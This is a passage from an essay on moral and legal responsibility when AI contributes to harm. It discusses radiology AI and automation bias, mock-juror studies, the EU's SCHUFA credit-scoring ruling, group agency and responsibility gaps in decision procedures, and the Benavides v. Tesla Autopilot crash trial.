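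Finally, the radiologist and the AI may both have called the scan abnormal without anyone acting on the bleed. Perhaps they both marked the scar of an old stroke, and she stopped searching once she had found something, a common error in radiology. She could have checked the rest of the scan, so she bears some blame. Or perhaps she reported the bleed correctly, but the report reached the stroke team only after the injection. Then the blame belongs to whoever neglected the handover, which includes her if it was her job to phone the team.

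### The standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach injured him. Most of the dispute is over breach. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

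English courts use a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. A later case, *Bolitho*, lets a judge reject that body's opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on harm caused by AI. The law firm Clyde & Co writes in its commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that *Bolam* still applies. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, agrees that both cases still apply, but notes that no court has yet clarified how to apply them to care given with AI.

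A standard based on what competent doctors do offers little guidance until their practice is settled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Doctors who do use it may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. The standard could also become stricter. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

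In principle, the radiologist can avoid liability, because a court should judge her decision by the information she had. If she had good reasons to override the AI, she wasn't negligent just because it was right. She is still in a bind because she doesn't know which reasons a court will accept.

It also lets radiologists avoid liability in a way that is bad for patients. A radiologist can protect herself against nearly every claim for missed disease by reporting a scan as abnormal whenever she or the AI flags it. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, describes part of the pressure to do this in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). Baird thinks that disagreeing with an AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

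### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers study blame with invented ones. Michael Bernstein, also at Brown, and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two cases in which a patient sued a radiologist. In one the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other an abnormality in the chest, after which the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. Participants then decided whether the radiologist was liable. For the brain bleed, they sided with the patient at these rates:

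| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. In the remaining condition, the AI found the bleed and participants learned its error rate. Bernstein says people who know AI is imperfect have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

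The difference between 56 and 50 percent could easily be chance in groups of this size, so an AI's agreement may not protect a radiologist much. The jump to nearly 75 percent is more serious. Some of the extra blame may be deserved, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has passed up a chance to catch her mistake. But she deserves more blame only if she handled the warning badly, and the AI's being right doesn't show that she did.

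Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right. This would explain the harsh verdicts on radiologists who contradict it, but not why disclosing the AI's error rate also helped those who had agreed with it. Perhaps participants reasoned, sensibly, that a bleed must be hard to see if an AI that seldom misses one missed it. Or the error rate may have reminded them that everyone makes mistakes.

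In March 2026 Bernstein, Baird and others published a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. This time the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always disagreed with it. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did.

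The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. The participants' leniency still seems reasonable, because reading the scan without help is evidence of care, and care ought to affect blame. One could argue, though, that overlooking a bleed twice is worse than overlooking it once. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability.

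### Do doctors judge differently?

In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so other doctors' opinions matter more than a jury's would. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about Ella, an ovarian cancer patient whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

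Americans gave the highest rating, 5.45 on average, to a doctor who accepted advice to use the standard dose, and the lowest, 4.74, to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting scored 5.16 and rejecting 5.03, a difference too small to matter. German physicians followed the same pattern but were more generous, with averages of about 6.0 for accepting standard advice and 5.3 for rejecting it. The American results also match an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

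An AI's support seems to make up for departing from usual practice. Legal scholars had feared instead that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice even when it was better for the patient. But all of these averages are above the middle of the scale, so even the doctor who rejected standard advice seemed fairly reasonable to most people. A recommendation can also make an unreasonable decision look reasonable. A doctor who accepted an odd dose without asking why it suited Ella deserves criticism, whatever the AI said.

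### When both partners fail

Bernstein's first experiment compared verdicts on radiologists with and without an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* instead compares an AI partner with a human one, in four experiments about bank lending. In the first, 302 people imagined that they and a partner had approved loans together and that an audit had found their team responsible for discrimination. They rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Those with an AI partner averaged 48, and those with a human partner averaged 41.

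In the second experiment, 602 people judged someone else, called Employee 1. When the team had falsified clients' finances, Employee 1 received about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. For a filing error, Employee 1 received 65 and 54. The gap was 9 to 10 points in two further experiments, with 296 and 601 people. Participants saw the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and in the second experiment this perception accounted for a little under half of the gap.

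The slider in the second experiment had Employee 1 at one end and the partner at the other, so any responsibility a participant took away from the AI went to the human. This design assumes the pie model that Blomberg and Hindriks reject. Someone who thinks an AI can't be responsible for anything would have to move the slider towards Employee 1, even if she blamed him no more than she would if his partner were human. The experiments are good evidence about how people divide responsibility when they have to, but they don't show that the human deserves more blame because the partner is an AI.

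Outcomes also influence people's judgements. *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (Merz and Terrucha, 2026) used a game in which a fair choice can accidentally lead to an unfair result. In preliminary results, participants punished mainly according to the result, and the decision-maker's intentions made only a marginal difference. Radiologists have particular reason to worry about this. As an example of hindsight bias, *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

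An AI can make hindsight bias worse. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings on the images, so a jury might see the scan with the bleed already marked. The mark is fair evidence that the radiologist had a warning, but it does little to show that the bleed was obvious.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study, had the same radiologists look for lung cancer on chest X-rays with and without AI results. Without AI, they missed 2.7 percent of the abnormal X-rays. When the AI results wrongly showed no abnormality, the radiologists missed between 20.7 and 33 percent, depending on the version of the experiment. When the AI results wrongly showed an abnormality, the false-alarm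 rate rose from 51.4 percent to more than 80 percent. The rate was above half even without AI, which suggests that the task was unlike the radiologists' usual work, so the size of the effect in hospitals may be quite different.

These radiologists found nearly every abnormality when they worked alone, so incompetence can't explain the extra misses. But they resisted the wrong advice at least two-thirds of the time, so competent readers can resist it. A radiologist has a strong excuse if nobody warned her about the bias, the AI's result appeared before she had looked at the image, and she had three minutes for each scan. Her excuse is weak if she had training and plenty of time, noticed a shadow and talked herself out of it.

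When the radiologist has a good excuse, the blame passes to someone else only if that person could have reduced the bias and had reason to do so. Managers who choose the order in which results appear are obvious candidates, as are those who provide no training. In evidence to Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), health professionals warned that a lack of AI-specific training increases the risk of automation bias, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning.

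But a workflow that causes automation bias may still be the right choice. Suppose an AI wrongly clears 20 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. At the rates in the pilot study, radiologists would miss between four and seven of those 20. Working alone, they would miss about 27 of all 1,000. If the AI helps them catch nearly all of the other 980, patients are better off overall, although a few would have done better with an unaided doctor. Whether the hospital wronged those few depends on whether it could reasonably have protected them, for example by having radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital that knew about the problem and skipped this step only to save a minute per scan would be hard to defend.

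### Clinician, hospital and developer

Professional guidance holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make using AI. In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* takes this position and adds that those who created, tested or updated the system, including employers, remain responsible for that work once the system is in use. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* (2026) also makes doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. In Japan, a 2018 ministry notice defines AI as a tool and gives the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has more influence on doctors' decisions.

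The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) requires radiologists to be able to interpret the images without the AI and to assess whether its output is valid. Each practice should set up a governance group, test a system on local data before relying on it, and keep monitoring its performance. Manufacturers should explain the system's intended use and announce new versions in advance, and the College encourages them to provide confidence scores where regulations allow. The College cautions against using the document in court to set a legal standard of care.

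The College suggests that practices monitor how often each radiologist overrides the AI, to find people who need training or systems that perform poorly. This is useful, but radiologists who know their overrides are being counted may defer to the AI more often. If a practice treated frequent overriding as a fault, it would share the blame when a radiologist deferred to a wrong result.

Legal liability is divided slightly differently. Clyde & Co say that the non-delegable duty of hospital trusts covers AI, so a trust still owes the patient proper care when it relies on someone else's system. NHS Resolution thinks claims are far more likely to target the NHS organisation than the developer, though a manufacturer may be liable under product law if its system malfunctions. It advises hospitals to set out in their contracts how they would recover money from the supplier, and it wants doctors to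 record why they followed or overrode the AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that in Romania a hospital can be liable for negligently selecting, implementing or supervising a system, while the doctor is liable for using it inappropriately.

Automation bias makes it hard to separate the doctor's decision from the tool, because a badly presented result changes what she decides. A regulator who looks only at who signed the report will blame her for something the hospital could have prevented. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, similarly argues in eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) that doctors should not automatically bear the liability when a tool that others developed, supplied or implemented contributes to harm.

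### Volunteering to take responsibility

If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care, the patient faces a responsibility gap. Lang and colleagues want all three to close it by volunteering to share responsibility. They borrow Kiener's idea that saying "it was my fault" can make the speaker responsible, as sometimes happens when people settle a dispute by accepting blame that nobody can assign with confidence.

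Lang and colleagues base the duty to volunteer on the choice to use an opaque system. A hospital gives up some understanding of its own diagnoses if it adopts one, and keeps the errors and biases of unaided doctors if it doesn't. Either way it knowingly accepts some ignorance, so it should accept the consequences. They also think victims are owed improvement. A New York hospital introduced a new discharge policy and extra checklists after it wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy in 2012 and he died of sepsis. Lang and colleagues see these changes as owed to the boy and his family, as well as protection for future patients. Doctors can't correct an opaque AI in this way, which is one reason to ask its developers to do it.

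An obvious objection is that this is unfair to the radiologist. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she arguably ought to defer to it, yet she must bear the consequences when deferring goes wrong. Drawing on the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, Lang and colleagues reply that in some situations the only permissible option is a heroic one. This mostly restates the unfairness. Their better reply is that she should not bear the consequences alone, because everyone involved knew that the system would sometimes fail.

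But the hospital chose to buy the system and the company chose how to design it, while the radiologist may have had no say in either decision. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports interviews in which physicians accepted final responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how AI systems work. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely. Patients wanted a physician to be responsible. Their wish for a definite person to turn to is reasonable, but it doesn't show that this person deserves blame.

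Volunteering can also harm the radiologist. Lang and colleagues argue that an accurate AI should reduce errors and therefore lawsuits, so clinicians as a group need not lose by apologising. But an individual radiologist can still lose if her apology becomes evidence against her. In England, NHS Resolution's schemes would cover the negligence claim, but a patient could still complain to her regulator. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to *Health Service Journal* figures reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. It closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation.

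The proposal works better if the hospital speaks first. It chose the system, could find out how often the system fails, and can pay compensation. The radiologist can then tell the patient what she saw on the scan and why she deferred, without confessing to a fault she didn't commit.

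## Credit scores: when does the machine's output count as the decision?

A radiologist can examine the scan herself before she agrees with an AI. A bank clerk who receives a credit score often sees only a number, which another company calculated from records the clerk can't check. If she refuses a loan because the number is low, it is unclear how much of the decision was hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case.

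### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions.

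SCHUFA, not the lender, argued that somebody else had made the decision. This mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the only decision was made by a person at the bank, OQ would have had no claim under Article 22 against anyone.

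The CJEU disagreed. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the score's effect, it relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is insufficient. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

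The judges wanted to prevent a loophole. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain to OQ how it scored her, and the bank could not have explained because it didn't know. The ruling places that duty on the scoring company, which can explain the score. It also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to Germany to settle whether German law provides such an exemption.

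### What remains of the sign-off

Banks may well have had people involved, but those people followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that this was enough for the court to treat the score as the decision. A person's signature does not make the decision human if the score nearly always determines the result. How heavily a lender must rely on the score remains open because, as the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the CJEU took its account of the banks' reliance from the German court. The answer might be different for a lender that follows scores less often.

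Those habits are hard to infer from statistics. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applications with low scores. The figures would be the same whether its clerks refused at a glance or read every payslip, formed their own view and found that the score was usually right. Applications containing something the score could not reflect, such as a signed contract for a better job, would be more revealing. If the clerks refuse those applicants just as often, they are adding nothing to the score.

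The test also depends on a bank's general practice, while blame depends on what a particular person did. A clerk who spends an hour on one file and then agrees with the score has made a real decision, even if her colleagues' habits bring the score under Article 22. A clerk who refuses everyone without reading their files can't cite the ruling as an excuse. The CJEU decided what counts as a decision in data-protection law, but it did not shift responsibility for the bank's refusals from the bank to SCHUFA.

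By contrast, the officer who negotiated the baker's loan with an AI adviser told it about the bus stop, and its forecast changed. It would be odd to call that result solely automated. But if nearly every such conversation at her bank ended with the adviser's first proposal unchanged, a court might give the conversations as little weight as the CJEU gave the sign-off.

The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the agency had used and how, and that providing a formula was not enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's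 right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

A company can owe an explanation that it is unable to give. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), points out that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt or thresholds that produced a particular result. If the supplier has updated the model since an applicant was refused credit, it may be impossible to find out why they were refused.

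The EU's AI Act addresses the human sign-off by regulating how companies design and use the AI system. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Lenders must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

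These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The regulation also relaxes a training duty, so companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

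Once the oversight duty applies, a lender could comply with it and still violate the SCHUFA ruling, because the Act requires that a clerk be able to override the score, while the "draws strongly" test depends on whether clerks ever override it.

### The bank as an agent

If the clerk added little and the scoring company never dealt with the applicant, the bank is an obvious candidate for responsibility. But a bank consists of people, contracts and computers, so one may doubt that it can be responsible for anything beyond what its staff did.

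The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can be an agent. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A bank can meet all three conditions. Its lending manual may treat one-off catering contracts as regular income, its board may have set a target for defaults, and it lends accordingly. No employee needs to hold that belief or care about that target personally.

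List argues that this is more than a figure of speech, because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people. Pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, even if they share an intention.

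Blame requires more than agency, since animals are agents too. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet such conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they met them or if someone had arranged to take over the liability.

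Many banks will soon have both human and AI members. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks what happens to an organisation's responsibility when AI agents take over roles from people. We don't hold a dog morally guilty for dirtying the carpet, because it doesn't understand morality, and Storrs-Fox thinks present AI systems don't either. A company understands morality through its human members, and it still does when AI agents join. But it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right roles.

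On this account, a bank in the SCHUFA case may not be culpable for individual refusals if its clerks follow the score almost every time, and it could reduce its blame further by removing the clerks. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators should insist on people in the right roles. A simpler answer to this problem is that people at the bank decided to let the score settle applications and could have thought about whether this was fair, so the bank is culpable for that decision if it was a bad one.

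The mixed group of humans and AI may be the only group agent, in which case we can't blame the human staff as a group agent of their own. Storrs-Fox compares the human staff to a company's left-handed employees, who have no goals or plans as left-handers. The left-handers would not become a group agent even if AI agents took over every right-handed employee's job.

### Two officers and an AI

A group's judgement can differ from the judgements of its members, and this is one of List and Pettit's main reasons for treating it as an agent in its own right. In an invented case, two loan officers, Ines and Tom, assess an application together with an AI. The bank lends only if the applicant's income is stable and the debt is manageable. They answer as follows:

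| | Is income stable? | Is debt manageable? | Should the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The bank lends if the assessors vote on each condition and it draws the conclusion from those votes, but refuses if they vote on the loan itself. Each of the three assessors is consistent, so the inconsistency arises only when the bank combines their answers.

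If the assessors vote on the loan, the bank refuses it but has no reason to give the applicant, since most of them think the income is stable and most think the debt is manageable. If they vote on the conditions, the bank has coherent reasons, but it makes a loan that both human officers oppose and only the AI supports.

Suppose the bank votes on the conditions, lends, and the borrower defaults. Given how the others voted, Ines could have blocked the loan by saying the income was unstable, but she believed it was stable. Tom could also have blocked it by misreporting his view of the debt. It seems wrong to blame them for answering honestly. It makes more sense to blame whoever chose the voting rule, especially if the officers had no way to object when the result contradicted them both. The choice of rule is also the bank's, because the rule is part of how the bank forms its judgements.

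### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

Several papers from 2025 treat this kind of problem mathematically. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The idea comes from the principle that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 to attack it. The test ignores motives and care, but it shows exactly how much control a procedure gives each participant.

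To apply it, we draw the procedure as a tree and work backwards from the endings. To find out whether Tom could have stopped a loan, we first mark every ending in which the bank refuses. Then we mark each point where Tom chooses and at least one of his options leads to a mark, and each point where someone else chooses and all of their options lead to a mark. Tom is responsible for a loan if the path to it passed through a marked point.

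In a simple lending procedure, an AI screens applications, an officer reviews those it passes, and a loan needs the approval of both. If they approve a bad loan, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. If the AI passes a good applicant and the officer refuses, only she is responsible. But if the AI rejects a good applicant, nobody is responsible, because the officer can't revive the application and the AI could not have guaranteed a loan, since she might have refused it anyway. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) find the same pattern in American states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and changing which of them decides first doesn't help.

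So a person whom a machine wrongly screens out, like OQ, has nobody to hold responsible. A right to have the case reconsidered by an officer who can approve the application would give that person someone to hold responsible, because the officer could have prevented the refusal.

The papers use "diffusion" to mean that several participants are responsible for the same outcome, and they count it as a defect because each participant can blame the others. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that if two participants act in turn and each knows what the other has done, the only way to rule out diffusion is to make one of them a "dictator", who can bring about any outcome regardless of what the other does. They show that in a procedure without diffusion, someone always gains full control before the procedure ends. When there are only two participants,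 one of them can always make sure of getting that control first, which means that this participant was in control from the beginning.

This theorem implies that if neither the officer nor the AI can settle every outcome alone, both are responsible for at least one outcome. But the mathematics does not distinguish between them. If an AI can't be blamed, the applicant can turn only to the officer, even when the two share responsibility.

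Three or more participants can also use what Naumov and Tao call an "elected dictatorship", a procedure in which, whatever happens, at some stage one participant can determine the result either way. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, if everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure with a yes-or-no outcome never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. For example, a bank's AI could route each file to either Ines or Tom, who then decides alone. Every loan would have one responsible officer, but the bank would lose the benefit of a second opinion.

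The committee of Ines, Tom and the AI does not have this form. If they vote secretly and at the same time, nobody is responsible for the loan, because any two of them can outvote the third on both conditions. If they instead vote openly in turn and give the same answers, responsibility depends on the order. When the order is Ines, Tom, AI, both Tom and the AI are responsible. Ines had already called the debt unmanageable, so a "no" from Tom would have been the second and settled the matter. Because he did not vote "no", the AI had the deciding vote. When the order is AI, Ines, Tom, only Tom is responsible.

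Jiang and Naumov similarly find that, in general, putting people in order can close a gap but may create diffusion, and that a different order sometimes avoids both. It seems arbitrary that Tom's responsibility in the committee should depend on when he speaks. Voting last did give him more control, but to stop the loan he would have had to misreport his view of the debt.

The proofs about gaps also depend on what people know. When someone draws a straw from another person's fist, some choice would always have won, but we don't blame her for missing it. Naumov and Tao mention a proposed remedy, which is to count a person as responsible only if she knew which strategy would work. An officer who can veto any loan but can't tell which of the AI's forecasts are wrong is in much the same position, and her veto gives her little real control.

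A bank could feasibly test a three-person committee's procedures for these defects by computer, but the number of vote combinations grows quickly as members are added. Ten assessors answering one yes-or-no question can produce 1,024 patterns of votes, and thirty can produce more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method works for all procedures, and that detecting gaps is harder than detecting diffusion.

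Even when nobody could have prevented a harm, someone may have been able to prevent the gap in responsibility for it. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. They call the chair's responsibility second-order, and prove that when each participant acts once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level. At the bank, the manager who set up the committee could have chosen a procedure that made someone responsible for each loan. This supports the earlier suspicion that the choice of voting rule matters more than the votes.

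### Does blaming the bank let its staff off?

Holding organisations responsible can seem to leave no individual responsible. Shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who let the score determine the outcome and the clerks who never opened a file keep their jobs. Employees who expect the bank to take the blame may also become less careful. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* describes a "learned helplessness" in which people under time pressure increasingly leave responsibility to the algorithm.

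In an example from Naumov and Tao, a university dean avoids an unpopular decision by passing it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. Whatever the outcome, no committee member is individually responsible, but the dean is, because she could have decided the matter either way herself. Organisations do offer places to hide, as the objection says, but the people who hide there may still be responsible.

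Blomberg and Hindriks's argument against the pie model, which treats blame as a fixed total to be divided, applies here too. A clerk who refused applicants without reading their files was just as careless whether or not the bank was also at fault. The bank's policy may excuse her if it gave her only thirty seconds for each file, but her excuse would be the lack of time, and she would have it even if nobody blamed the bank.

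Some evidence suggests that people working with AI blame themselves too much. In the lending experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants took more responsibility for their team's failures when their teammate was an AI, although people usually shift blame away from themselves. But participants were asked only about the two teammates, so we don't know what they would have done if they could also have blamed the bank.

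Storrs-Fox answers the objection with the example of the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share may have been small, and only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* uses a similar case, in which a ship sinks because of sloppy maintenance, faults by the crew and a risky route that had been approved. On traditional accounts, the people involved are not fully responsible for the amount of harm, either individually or together.

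An organisation's failure can be more than the sum of its members' failures. Suppose a bank's complaints team knows that its AI keeps refusing nurses who work irregular shifts, and its risk team knows that a recent update changed how the AI reads irregular pay. Neither team has enough information to see the problem, and the bank has no procedure for combining what they know. The lack of a procedure is a fault in the organisation that would not appear on any list of its employees' mistakes. When a group's failure really is just the sum of its members' failures, a sceptic can reasonably reply that great harm does not require great blame, because everyone may have been only slightly careless.

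Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues argue in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that neither individual nor collective blame suits large networks of people and AI. Most accounts of collective responsibility require members to see themselves as part of the group and to intend the outcome together, and many such networks don't meet these conditions. The paper would put more weight on what participants owe each other in future and on improving the system. That would help the nurses who apply next year, but those the bank has already refused can reasonably want more, including a fresh decision and an admission that the refusal was wrong.

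Blaming the bank can also make it easier to see what its employees should have done. Ines and Tom can be blamed for keeping quiet if they both saw the bank make a loan that neither supported, and neither told a manager. They are not to blame for their honest answers, or for a voting rule they didn't choose.

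## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between a driver and a driving system

Blomberg and Hindriks think it is a mistake to treat blame as a fixed total for the participants to divide. But when several parties contribute to an injury, Florida law asks the jury to assign each a percentage of fault, and the judge uses those percentages to calculate damages. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, George McGee, 67 percent responsible for a crash that killed a young woman, and Tesla, whose software was steering his car, 33 percent responsible. The jury assigned no share to the software itself because the law treats it as part of Tesla's product.

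### The crash on Card Sound Road

In June 2025, about five weeks before the verdict, Judge Beth Bloom set out the largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane, and its adaptive cruise control limited the speed to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, but the car kept steering itself.

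Within about a minute McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it on the floor. He was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign, and he later accepted that he would have had a clear view of it from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, some 150 feet from the Tahoe. The car pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

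McGee's formal role was to supervise Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale, which means it helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. But in the last minute before the crash, McGee was setting the speed and Autopilot was steering, so the car's movement depended on both.

### What each side argued

McGee settled separately with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial. They said the car was defective because it lacked three features: geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention, and better automatic braking to respond to hazards outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these features and argues that Tesla didn't need them.

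The plaintiffs had good evidence on the first two. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was meant only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on along Card Sound Road. McGee's car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned it. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

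The plaintiffs also blamed the way Tesla described the system. McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee heard this or any similar statement. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers therefore understood the system, but 7 percent of all Tesla drivers is still a lot of people.

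Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) points out that his foot was on the accelerator and says no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. Florida law requires a design to be judged by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, and Tesla says no comparable 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. The Chamber adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for objects that aren't there and be hit from behind.

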